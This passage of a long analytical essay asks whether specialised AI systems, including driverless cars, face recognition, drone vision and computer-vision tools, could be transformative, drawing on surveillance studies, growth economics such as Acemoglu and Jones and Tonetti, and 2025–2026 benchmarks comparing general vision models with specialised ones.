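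Waymo's suspension of freeway service in May was a small version of the switching-off test. In July and August, before freeway service had fully returned, Californians took about 288,000 Waymo rides a week, 9% fewer than in June. In September they took 357,000 a week. The people who stopped riding evidently travelled another way or stayed at home, and this caused no wider disruption in the state. Driverless cars have not yet transformed driving, even in the narrow sense.

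Driverless cars could still transform driving. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If driverless cars made up most traffic and kept even half of their present advantage over human drivers in serious crashes, going back to human drivers would kill many thousands more people a year, and few people would still have the skill to drive for a living. Earlier signs of such a change would include many households in a large city giving up their cars because of driverless taxis, or planners there removing parking that residents no longer need. The change would be more likely to last if a driverless service made a profit without support from Alphabet or outside investors.

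### What face recognition made possible

Face recognition lets police identify people in a crowd without stopping them. A neural network is trained to turn each face into a list of numbers, so that pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give different ones. Software then compares that list with the list for one stored picture, as a passport gate does, or searches for a match among millions.

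Deep learning made face searches on a national scale reliable. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested commercial algorithms on good portraits of about 12 million people. The best algorithm failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches, compared with about 4% for the best algorithm in 2014.

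In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), the same NIST team tested 189 algorithms on some 18 million pictures. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often in some demographic groups than in others. False matches were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces and least common for Eastern European ones. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training pictures matter. The rate of missed matches varied much less between groups.

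In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shop's security video. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave biases in such software out of their levels of transformation. They consider them serious but reversible, since societies have made progress against discrimination. Better training data and stricter matching thresholds can reduce these biases.

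Searching crowds multiplies even a tiny error rate. If *f* is the chance that the software wrongly matches a passer-by to one name on a watchlist, and the list has *N* names, the chance of a false alarm is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^{N} \approx Nf$$

as long as *Nf* is small. Mansfield (2023), in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the system that London's Metropolitan Police uses. At one threshold it recognised 89% of the people on the list and raised a false alarm for about one passer-by in 6,000, with a list of 10,000 names. At the same threshold a city that scanned a million faces a day would get about 170 false alarms a day. A list of a million names would flag roughly one innocent passer-by in 60. Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that threshold, but lower thresholds produced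 more false alarms for Black people.

The police used a stricter threshold in practice. In the year to September 2025 they reported scanning more than three million faces, with ten false alerts and 962 arrests. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, though ten cases are too few to measure a difference.

### Has it changed what governments and citizens do?

Arrests show that face recognition is useful, but police also make arrests without it. Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, compared 268 cities and found that those that adopted face recognition had lower rates of serious violence and homicide than they would have had without it. Cities that buy the software may also change their policing in other ways, so it is uncertain how much of the difference the software caused.

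The evidence for political effects is more direct. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, uses Chinese government purchasing records and data on local protests. Authorities bought more face recognition after unrest. Good weather usually brings people onto the streets, but it later led to less protest in places that had bought more of the technology. Weather does not depend on local politics, so this comparison is more convincing than counting protests before and after a purchase. It does not show how long the effect lasts, and the protest data come from news reports, which miss some events.

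Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expected politics to matter more than technology in deciding whether surveillance irreversibly strengthened authoritarian governments. Events since then support this view. San Francisco banned its city agencies from using face recognition in 2019. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few serious purposes. The same software was available in China, where the government made the opposite choice.

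Face recognition is therefore not practically irreversible where opponents can win elections or go to court. Authoritarian states are a harder case, because surveillance might stop a group motivated to reverse the change from organising. The Chinese evidence makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because China's government suppressed dissent effectively before it had face recognition. The case for a narrowly transformative effect would be much stronger if protest stayed lower for decades in heavily monitored places than in similar places without the cameras, or if successive governments kept a system they had promised to remove. It would be weaker if protesters learned to evade the cameras or a new government dismantled them.

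### What machine vision adds to drones

Drones have clearly changed the war in Ukraine, but a person steers most of them. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute, Watling and Reynolds (2025) estimated that small drones caused 60–70% of Russian equipment damage and losses. They also reported that 60–80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which pilots fly using video from an onboard camera, failed to reach their targets.

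Vision software can help a drone continue when its pilot loses contact. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Bondar (2025) reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. An attack might then need one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

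These figures are rough. Much of the information comes from soldiers and manufacturers, who have reasons to exaggerate or to keep quiet, and outside observers cannot check most attacks. The two institutes' estimates for ordinary drones also differ. Watling and Reynolds's figures imply that 20–40% of them get through, so software that raised the rate to 70–80% would make a drone about two to four times as effective. Bondar's figures imply four to eight times. The measures are not quite the same, since a drone can reach its target without destroying it, and results change as each side improves its jamming.

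The number of fully autonomous attacks is even less certain. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving the strike, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. A drone that only follows a target its pilot chose is therefore not fully autonomous, and it is often unclear from public information how much a person was involved. According to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), campaigners believe that armed forces have used fully autonomous drones in a few conflicts but not yet on a large scale.

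### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of talks, the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has two years to do this, and News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that it will also recommend whether the rules should be legally binding. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were among those opposed. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the text uses "develop".

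Campaigners want rules before autonomous weapons become too common to control. The convention's members set an encouraging precedent in 1995 by banning blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, but those lasers were never central to how armies fought. A government that believes its enemy's drones will keep flying despite jamming has a strong reason to want the same ability, whatever treaties it signs. Much of the software and equipment also has civilian uses, so compliance with a ban would be hard to check.

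War is therefore the domain where a narrowly transformative effect is most likely. Small drones may already have had one, because any army that expects to face them must now plan for them. But that change came largely from cheap aircraft and human pilots. Without vision networks, armies would still have those drones but would lose more of them to jamming. Machine vision has not yet been shown to have changed war irreversibly by itself.

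Independent counts of attacks in which software chose the target would help to settle the question. So would evidence that armies without such software lose to otherwise similar armies that have it. A binding agreement that major arms producers signed and obeyed would be evidence that the change is reversible. If autonomous drones became as common as piloted ones before the experts finished their work, it would be hard to argue that any motivated group could still reverse the change.

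## What would these gains add up to across the whole economy?

Cheaper work and faster research would both raise output, so economists can estimate how much specialised systems might contribute by those two routes. Weapons and surveillance can also change a society, but they can do so without adding to its output. Jones and Tonetti found in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that total factor productivity in American private business has grown by about 1.2% a year since 1950. Income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. These rates already include the effects of electric motors, computers and the internet. To match electricity, a new technology would have to supply a large part of this growth for decades, or add to it.

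### Adding up the savings

Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten, turns savings on single tasks into a gain for the whole economy. If *s* is the share of the economy's costs that goes to the affected tasks and *c* is the average proportion by which those costs fall, then

$$\frac{\Delta \mathrm{TFP}}{\mathrm{TFP}} \approx s \times c$$

where TFP is total factor productivity. Suppose a bracket factory spends 3% of its budget on inspection and cameras cut the cost of inspection by 40%. The factory can then make the same number of brackets with 1.2% less labour and capital. Adding up such savings across all firms, in proportion to their size, gives the gain for the economy. Nobody needs to know where the inspectors go next, because the formula values their time at what employers paid for it.

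Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to estimate the effect of AI over ten years. The calculation, which first appeared in 2024, has five steps:

1. About 20% of the work in the American economy, by value, is exposed to AI. This figure comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, the study of language models.
2. Firms will find it worthwhile to automate 23% of the exposed work. This figure comes from the first cost study of computer vision, by Svanberg and colleagues. The affected share is therefore 20% × 23% = 4.6%.
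3. Where firms use AI, labour costs fall by 27% on average, judging by experiments with language models.
4. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks (about 0.53), so their total cost falls by about 14%.
5. The gain in total factor productivity is 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66%.

Spread over ten years, this adds less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth. Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Later uses will include tasks that depend on context and have no such measure. Allowing for them lowers his estimate to less than 0.53%. That reduction matters less for computer vision, where success is usually easy to define, as in checking whether a bracket is cracked.

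The illustrative results below come from applying the same formula to vision alone, using the shares of pay from the two cost studies and Acemoglu's labour share of 0.53.

| Pay for the work that vision systems take over | Productivity gain if labour costs fall by 27% | Productivity gain if the work becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% of all pay (worth automating if each firm builds its own systems) | 0.06% | 0.2% |
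| 1.6% of all pay (every exposed visual task in the first study) | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 4% of all pay (the upper limit in the later study) | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Even the largest of these gains equals less than two years of ordinary productivity growth, and it would happen only once. But like the cost studies, the table leaves out new uses and better quality.

### Is Acemoglu's estimate too low?

Acemoglu's estimate is a total for ten years, though it is easy to misread as an annual rate. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about a draft in which the estimate was still 0.71%, stresses this and says a rise of 0.71 percentage points a year would have been plausible. According to Jones and Tonetti, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same basic method with different data and got about 0.7 points a year, ten times Acemoglu's annual rate.

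The 23% is probably the weakest number in the calculation. It applies to firms that each build their own vision systems, whereas a company that sells a language model spreads its development cost over millions of customers, who often need no engineers of their own. The same study's figure of 88%, for one system that serves the whole economy, may fit language models better.

| Share of exposed work that firms automate | Productivity gain over ten years, with Acemoglu's other numbers |
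|---|---|
| 10.8% (separate systems, later study) | 0.3% |
| 23% (separate systems, first study) | 0.66% |
| 88% (one shared system, first study) | 2.5% |

A 2024 estimate for computer vision is therefore a poor guide to other kinds of AI, but replacing it does not by itself produce a boom. Even the most generous replacement gives a gain of only a quarter of a percentage point a year. To reach 0.7 points a year with 88% of exposed work automated, labour costs on that work would have to fall by about 75%, compared with Acemoglu's 27%. Much larger effects would require AI to do most of each task, or to reach far more than 20% of work.

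*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more basic objection that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole economic effect but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. His method does count only the gains from doing existing work more cheaply, and it leaves out any inventions that follow. This omission may be small for a specialised system that reads X-rays, but it matters far more for AI that speeds up research, whose effects need a different calculation.

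### Why a free task adds so little

Hulten's theorem is an approximation that works best for small savings. When the cost of a task falls towards zero, the gain also depends on how easily the economy can use more of that task in place of others.

Economists measure how easily one task can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others, people use about σ% more of it relative to them. When σ is 1, the extra use offsets the lower price, and the task's share of total spending stays constant. When σ is below 1, that share shrinks. This happens with inspection, because a factory will not inspect each bracket a hundred times even if inspection is free. The factory still needs people to cut the steel, pack the brackets and drive them to customers. A weak link is a task that holds back total output because other tasks cannot easily replace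 it.

A simple illustration shows how much difference weak links make. Imagine an economy in which people do all the work, spread evenly over many equally important tasks. A share *s* of the tasks then becomes free and unlimited. With σ below 1, two things raise output:

- The free tasks no longer hold anything back. Even if nobody changes job, output rises by the factor (1−*s*)^(−σ/(1−σ)).
- The people who used to do the free tasks move to the others. Each remaining task now has 1/(1−*s*) times as many workers, so output rises by that factor as well.

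Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = (1-s)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

With σ = 0.5 and *s* = 4%, the upper limit for visual work, output is multiplied by 1/0.96², an increase of about 8.5%. Half of the gain comes from the workers who move. The table shows how the answer changes with σ.

| σ | Gain if 4% of work becomes free and nobody moves | Gain if the freed workers move | Share of work that must become free to double output |
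|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0% | 4.2% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.8% | 6.0% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 4.2% | 8.5% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 13.0% | 17.7% | 16% |

A gain of 8.5% equals about four years of growth at the usual 2%. If it took twenty years to arrive, it would add about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth and then stop. The 8.5% is an upper limit, since real vision systems cost money and would not replace every hour of visual work. Doubling output would take more than seven times as much free work as all of computer vision could provide.

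The result depends heavily on σ, which the evidence suggests is well below 1. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in the January 2026 version of their paper and 0.3 in the March version. Most studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital find values between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms changing which tasks they automate, which makes replacement look easier, so σ itself should be lower.

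Computers provide a more direct test. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If tasks replaced each other easily, the economy should have shifted towards whatever computers do, and owners of computers should be earning a growing share of income. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. People use vastly more computing, but its price has fallen so much that they spend a smaller part of their income on it.

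In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, Jones (2026) applied the same reasoning to software, which makes up about 2% of American output. Unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer if σ is 0.5, and less than 1% richer if it is 0.3. Automating all the thinking work that people do at computers, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of output, would raise output by 50% if σ is 0.5 and by just under 20% if it is 0.3. These figures are on the low side because they leave out the gain from workers who move to other tasks.

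Weak links also affect who receives the gains. Radiologists' pay has risen since AI began to read scans, which Jones attributes to the other tasks in the job becoming more valuable as reading got easier. He expects taxi drivers' pay to fall, because a driverless car can take over their whole job.

### What if automation keeps spreading?

All of these calculations use a fixed list of tasks. In practice the list grows, and Jones and Tonetti find that most of the benefit has come from this growth. When a firm first switches a task to a machine, the machine costs about as much as the worker, so the immediate gain is small, but it grows because machines improve faster than people. Machines' productivity on the tasks they perform has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity on the tasks they still do.

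Jones and Tonetti then calculate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Productivity grew by 1.2% a year over that period, which raised it by a factor of about 2.4. Without the newly automated tasks, it would have risen by only about 12%.

This is good evidence in favour of specialised systems. Combine harvesters, welding robots and spreadsheets are all specialised, and together such tools seem to have produced most of the productivity growth since the war. No single one had to be transformative. But the process took more than seventy years, reached almost every industry and did not make growth any faster. Jones considers it possible that AI will be another of the great inventions that kept growth at 2% when it would otherwise have slowed.

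The 87% is based on shaky data. No official record shows which tasks machines did each year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate it, a step they call "heroic". It estimated that 33% of tasks in private business were automated in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In the January version, halving the estimated speed of automation cut the share of growth that depended on automation by about two-thirds.

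They built a model to look ahead, in which research also consists of tasks that machines can take over. Automation produces more ideas, which improve the machines, which makes it worthwhile to automate more tasks. They first ran the model assuming that automation continues as it has in the private economy since 1950. In March they added a scenario in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

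| | January 2026 | March 2026 | Jones's talk, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output by 2040 if past automation continues | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Extra output by 2060 if past automation continues | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Yearly growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers | – | 9.6% | 13% |

Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary and warn that its numbers may change, as they have twice this year. The slow case has been fairly stable, though. It is slow because the tasks people still do hold back everything else, even when machines do most of the work.

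The extra output in the table is the gain over an economy that keeps growing at a constant rate, so it is not the whole contribution of AI. Constant growth already requires new tasks to be automated every year. Specialised systems could account for much of that ordinary growth and still leave the extra output in 2040 at 4%.

The slow case is the more natural guide for specialised systems because it extends the history of machines that each do one thing. The fast case needs rapid improvement in tasks of every kind, including many for which nobody has collected training data. Jones and Tonetti list rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient through the night among the tasks that people may go on doing for decades. If 5% of tasks could never be automated, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which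 Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year.

Critics mostly dispute the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) calls much of Jones's analysis sensible but expects automation to come earlier than he does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint on growth. Past data cannot settle the dispute, because no earlier technology in them learned new tasks as quickly as the optimists expect AI to.

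### Could AI make research itself faster?

In the January version, Jones and Tonetti also added a one-time 25% rise in research productivity to the automation already in their model. After twenty years, output was 22% above trend, compared with 4% without the rise. In this model at least, better research therefore has a much larger effect on output than cheaper inspection.

If σ is between 0.3 and 0.5, the weak-link formula implies that vision systems would have to take over roughly 11% to 14% of all research work, at no cost, to make research 25% more productive. They have probably passed that level in brain mapping and in some parts of cell biology and ecology. That level is hard to believe for research as a whole, because most research involves no large collection of images.

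Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated the effect of AI on research from computer vision itself. They start from a standard description of how new ideas arise:

$$\dot{A} = B\,K_R^{\beta}\,L_R^{\gamma}\,A^{\theta}$$

*A* is the stock of ideas, which determines productivity, and the dot means its increase per year. *K_R* is the capital used in research, such as laboratory equipment and computers, and *L_R* is the number of researchers. *B* is a constant. The exponents measure how strongly the output of new ideas depends on each input. If β is 0.2, 10% more research capital produces about 2% more new ideas a year.

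In the long run the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population, at a rate *n*. Capital can grow faster, because a richer economy can buy more computers. If productivity grows at a steady rate *g*, capital grows at *g* + *n*. The growth of ideas stays steady only if β(*g* + *n*) + γ*n* = (1 − θ)*g*, and solving this for *g* gives

$$g = \frac{(\beta+\gamma)\,n}{1-\beta-\theta}$$

A higher β raises growth both because each computer contributes more ideas and because the resulting growth pays for more computers. The table uses Besiroglu and colleagues' values of θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, and assumes that the population grows by 1% a year.

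| β | Share of research budgets spent on capital | Long-run productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1.0% |
| 0.10 | 20% | 1.3% |
| 0.20 | 33% | 2.0% |
| 0.30 | 43% | 3.5% |
| 0.40 | 50% | 8.0% |

Raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 doubles growth. Beyond that, growth rises ever more steeply, and in the formula it increases without limit as β approaches 0.5. Most American science and engineering now spends between 3% and 20% of its research budget on capital, so the effect on growth depends on how far AI would raise that share.

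To find out, Besiroglu and colleagues collected 151 vision models published between 2012 and 2021. The models had been tested on two benchmarks, one for sorting pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories and one for finding objects in everyday scenes. For each model, they recorded the computation used in training and the improvement over the earlier models used for comparison at the time. To measure each team's ability, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict from a paper's author records how often it would be cited and how good a journal it would appear in.

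They then estimated how much of the progress came from computation and how much from people. With the two benchmarks combined, 10% more computation was associated with about 1.5% to 1.8% faster progress, and 10% more human ability with about 3% faster progress. From this they calculate that an efficient research group would spend between 29% and 44% of its budget on computing. If all research became like this, productivity growth would rise to between 2.1% and 2.4% a year, which is 1.7 to 2 times the 1.2% average between 1948 and 2021. After fifty years of such growth, productivity would be about 1.6 to 1.8 times as high as it would be at the old rate.

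### From vision research to all research

The argument's largest extrapolation is from building AI to using it. The data describe people whose job was to build better vision models, where more computation directly improves the result. But a biologist who uses a vision model to outline cells may save weeks of drawing and still spend most of the budget on samples, microscopes and salaries. Laboratories that use AlphaFold likewise still have to grow crystals.

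The projected doubling of growth is also fragile, because Besiroglu and colleagues take only the split between computation and people from the vision data. They keep γ at 0.4, which earlier research on the whole economy supports, and raise β until the split matches. The vision data themselves give a γ of about 0.28 to 0.30 and a β of 0.15 to 0.18. Putting those values straight into the formula gives growth of only 1.2% to 1.5% a year, or 1 to 1.2 times the historical average. Their choice is defensible, because the size of both exponents depends on how one converts a benchmark score into an amount of progress, whereas the split between them does not. But the doubling of growth assumes that researchers' own contribution stays as large as before while the contribution of computers roughly quadruples.

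Vision also had unusually good data. ImageNet offers 1.28 million labelled training images, and extra computation helps less where examples are scarce. Besiroglu and colleagues expect that people will create data sets for any research problem with enough economic value. That has happened for some problems, but often slowly, as with the protein structures behind AlphaFold. They also point out that much the same methods now work for images, language and chemistry, and that the relation between computation and performance looks similar across these fields. This argument is stronger for AI research in general than for research in biology or engineering, where a prediction is usually only one step in the work.

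Weak links could also limit these gains. The formula for ideas implies σ = 1 between computers and scientists, so enough computing can always make up for a shortage of people. Besiroglu and colleagues tested this and found values close to 1, but their data cover the design of vision models, where trying a thousand variants can replace some thought. Researchers cannot do this when they need a clinical trial. If σ in most fields is nearer to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the economy, computing will take up a shrinking share of research spending as it gets cheaper, and the extra growth will fade.

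Smaller problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Papers that report their computation may come from groups that use it especially well, which would exaggerate its importance. But the figures include only the final training run, not the experiments before it, and such measurement errors tend to make computation look less important than it is.

The formula gives the rate at which growth would settle once all research had changed, but not how long that would take. Besiroglu and colleagues note that slow adoption would mean a long transition. This long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. If that number grew by only 0.5% a year, every growth rate in the table above would halve, and if it stopped growing, long-run growth would be zero for any β in the table.

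### How far each route could go

The labour saved by computer vision alone cannot bring about change on the scale of electricity. Even if all visual work were free and every displaced worker found another job, the gain would be about 6% to 9% at plausible values of σ. New uses could add to this, but to reach that scale they would have to be worth several times as much as the work that vision replaces.

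Specialised systems in many fields could together match the economic effect of electricity. At the same values of σ, making between 29% and 38% of all work free would double output, which is equivalent to 35 years of growth. This estimate assumes that vendors can share each system among many firms, as the cost studies require, and that displaced workers find other useful work. The growth in the automated share of tasks since 1950 shows that specialised machines can automate this much work over several decades.

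One extra percentage point of growth a year, sustained for fifty years, would leave output about 65% higher than it would otherwise have been. Faster research would reach that level sooner. Computer vision research has shown that one field can turn computing power into progress at the required rate. For the whole economy to gain this much, most other fields would have to do the same, and experiments would have to stop limiting the pace of research.

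Whether a change matches the industrial revolution depends on its speed as well as its size. If specialised systems automated half of all paid work, which is close to Karnofsky's threshold, the formula for free tasks implies that output would rise to 2.7 to 4 times its present level. Over a century, that would add 1 to 1.4 percentage points a year to growth, an effect more like electricity's. Over twenty years, it would add 5 to 7 points a year, faster than the United States has ever grown for so long. Jones argues that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links have gone, and most of the remaining ones are small, irregular tasks. If each of them needs its own data, tests and engineers, a century is more realistic than twenty years.

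## Can specialised systems remain an alternative now that general models can see?

A general-purpose model that can interpret images can do a small, irregular task without new training pictures or a team of engineers. For example, a baker can photograph a tray of fruit and ask whether any of it has spoiled. If the answers are accurate and cheap enough, general models could take over much of the work that believers in specialised systems expected thousands of separate networks to do.

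### Standard vision tasks

In 2025 general models performed much worse at vision tasks than specialised ones. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and several rivals on ordinary photographs. Most of the models could answer only in text, so the team broke each task into simple questions. To locate a sheep, their program divided the picture into nine squares, asked the model which ones contained part of the sheep, discarded the rest and repeated the process on what remained. With this help GPT-4o scored 61 out of 100 at detecting objects, against 91 for a specialised network. When the team asked directly for an object's coordinates, it scored 18. On ImageNet's 1,000 categories, GPT-4o classified 77% of images correctly and the best specialised network 91%.

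Just over a year later, the results were mixed. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other general models on 55 benchmarks. The table shows some of the tasks on which it compared them with a dedicated system. Higher scores are better except where the table reports error.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | 89.1 | 78.4 |
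| Outlining objects | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Locating structures in 3D medical scans | 73.9 | 59.4 |
| Outlining objects throughout a video | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| Locating the joints of the human body | 75.2 | 83.6 |
| Marking findings on chest X-rays | 61.5 | 81.8 |
| Telling cell types apart on tissue slides | 23.8 | 57.1 |
| Locating objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 |
| Restoring damaged photographs (decibels) | 17.7 | 30.7 |
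| Estimating depth (error) | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Reconstructing a scene in 3D (error) | 1.40 | 0.61 |

General models are best at understanding what a picture shows and worse at tasks that require exact measurement, faithful copying or expert knowledge of fine visual differences. On tissue slides, Astra could find and outline cell nuclei but often could not identify the cell type. When it directed an image model to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, the edited version showed five pins instead of four and a different lane number. Such errors hardly matter in a holiday photo, but an invented shadow on a medical scan could lead to unnecessary treatment.

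On some tasks, only one model, Astra, has the lead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 31 at detecting objects, and none of the other five models scored above 58 at outlining objects in video. People remain well ahead of Astra on some basic skills, scoring 99 to its 77 at visual recognition and 94 to its 83 at counting. Astra reads text as well as people do and does better than them at mathematical problems that involve pictures.

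Some of the study's comparisons are weak evidence about specialised networks. Astra beat the reference score for answering questions about medical images, but that score came from GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general model. Astra's lead on 3D scans is over a system from 2024. Rasheed and colleagues list no benchmarks on factory inspection, so the results don't show how well Astra would find a hairline crack in a steel bracket.

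### Medical images

General models have improved quickly in radiology but still fail on some difficult cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested diagnosis from images on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best general model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later the same laboratory, CRASH Lab, reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that the new Google model had passed the trainees.

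The second version of the test has 200 cases and requires a confidence rating with each answer, to measure how well confidence tracks accuracy. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Out of a possible 2,000 points, radiologists scored 989 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. The remaining gap is largely due to poor judgement about when to answer, since several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often.

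Models tuned for medicine did badly on this test because they attempted nearly every case and were often wrong. Other comparisons had similar results. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1% on previously unseen wound photographs, ahead of the medical models. Google's MedGemma did no better than Gemma 3, its counterpart without medical training. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) tested general and medical models of equal size for describing things that are not in the image, and the general models did better on all five types of image.

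These losing systems are chatbots with extra medical training, so their failure is weak evidence about a network that only looks for fractures. Commercial fracture software detects between 87% and 92% of fractures, according to the studies collected in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*. But the same review reports that in one emergency department the software found only 60% of dislocations and 25% of joint effusions (fluid in a joint). A doctor looking at the same X-ray would also want to know about these, and a general model can at least try to detect them as well as fractures.

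Scores for general models can look better than they are. Researchers often lay one scan over another and need to check that software has aligned them properly. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested general models on this task. Three-quarters of the real cases were misaligned, so calling every case misaligned would have scored 75%. Astra scored 80% to 90%, depending on how the team presented the images, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 93% at best, but several of the models' results were below 75%.

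None of this is the kind of evidence that the MASAI trial gave for breast-screening software. A benchmark of 200 unusual cases cannot show how well a general model would read 50,000 ordinary mammograms, nearly all of them normal.

### The price of a picture

Small networks are clearly faster. The inspection network that Liang and Osorio Rivera tested took 40 milliseconds per picture, while a general model that reasons at length before answering is far too slow for a production line. Reasoning is also expensive. Rasheed and colleagues found that more reasoning could multiply the cost of an answer by up to 13, sometimes for only a small improvement, while letting the model use software tools added 4% to 20%.

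Whether a specialised system or a general model is cheaper depends on how many pictures a firm checks, because a specialised system costs a great deal to build but almost nothing to run, while almost all the cost of a general model comes from running it. The illustrative table below shows how many pictures a firm would have to check each year before its own system became cheaper. It uses the two yearly costs from the bakery example, $159,000 for a bare-bones system and $631,000 for a full engineering project. The general model's prices per picture are assumptions, because the real price varies with the model and the amount of reasoning it does.

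| Price of one picture with a general model | Break-even, bare-bones system | Break-even, full project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | 159 million pictures | 631 million pictures |
| 1 cent | 16 million | 63 million |
| 10 cents | 1.6 million | 6.3 million |

A production line that photographs one bracket a second, day and night, takes about 32 million pictures a year. At one cent per picture, a general model would cost twice as much as a basic system of the factory's own. The mouse brain map's 2 petabytes of images equal roughly 2 billion one-megapixel pictures, so processing them once at the same price would cost $20 million.

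The small bakery is at the other end. If its five bakers sent 1,000 photographs a day to a general model at one cent each, the bakery would pay $3,650 a year, compared with the $14,000 it now spends on checking. So little work could not justify building a specialised system. The general model has the same role here as the shared service in the cost studies. Somebody would still have to install the camera and find out how often the model misses bad fruit, but the bakery would not need to hire engineers.

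General models compete most strongly for the small, irregular tasks that specialised systems have struggled to reach. Specialised networks are least likely to be displaced where the volume is enormous and the task never changes.

### Making narrow models out of general ones

The two kinds of model are also becoming harder to separate, because a general model is often the raw material for a specialised one. One method is distillation, in which engineers train a small network to imitate a large one. Suppose a large network looks at a damaged bracket and gives a probability of 88% to "crack", 12% to "scratch" and less than 1% to "rust". A human label would say only "crack". The large network's answer also tells the small one that cracks look more like scratches than like rust. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities,

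$$L=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *p* is the large network's probability for each category, *q* the small network's and *z* the large network's raw score. The small network's probabilities come from its own scores in the same way. Engineers usually set *T* above 1, which evens out the probabilities so that the small ones have more influence.

Distillation makes financial sense at the prices in the previous table. At one cent per picture, a general model could label 25,000 training pictures for $250, and the small network trained on them could then check millions of brackets for almost nothing. The small network would also learn the general model's mistakes, so distillation works only for tasks that the general model already does well.

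*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) investigated whether narrow models need general ones. The first experiment used strings of zeros and ones. In each of four easy tasks, a network had to say whether the number of ones in four particular positions was odd or even. The hard task asked the same about all sixteen positions. Of 40 networks trained on both the easy and hard tasks, 27 learned the hard one. None of the 40 trained on the hard task alone learned it, even after two billion examples.

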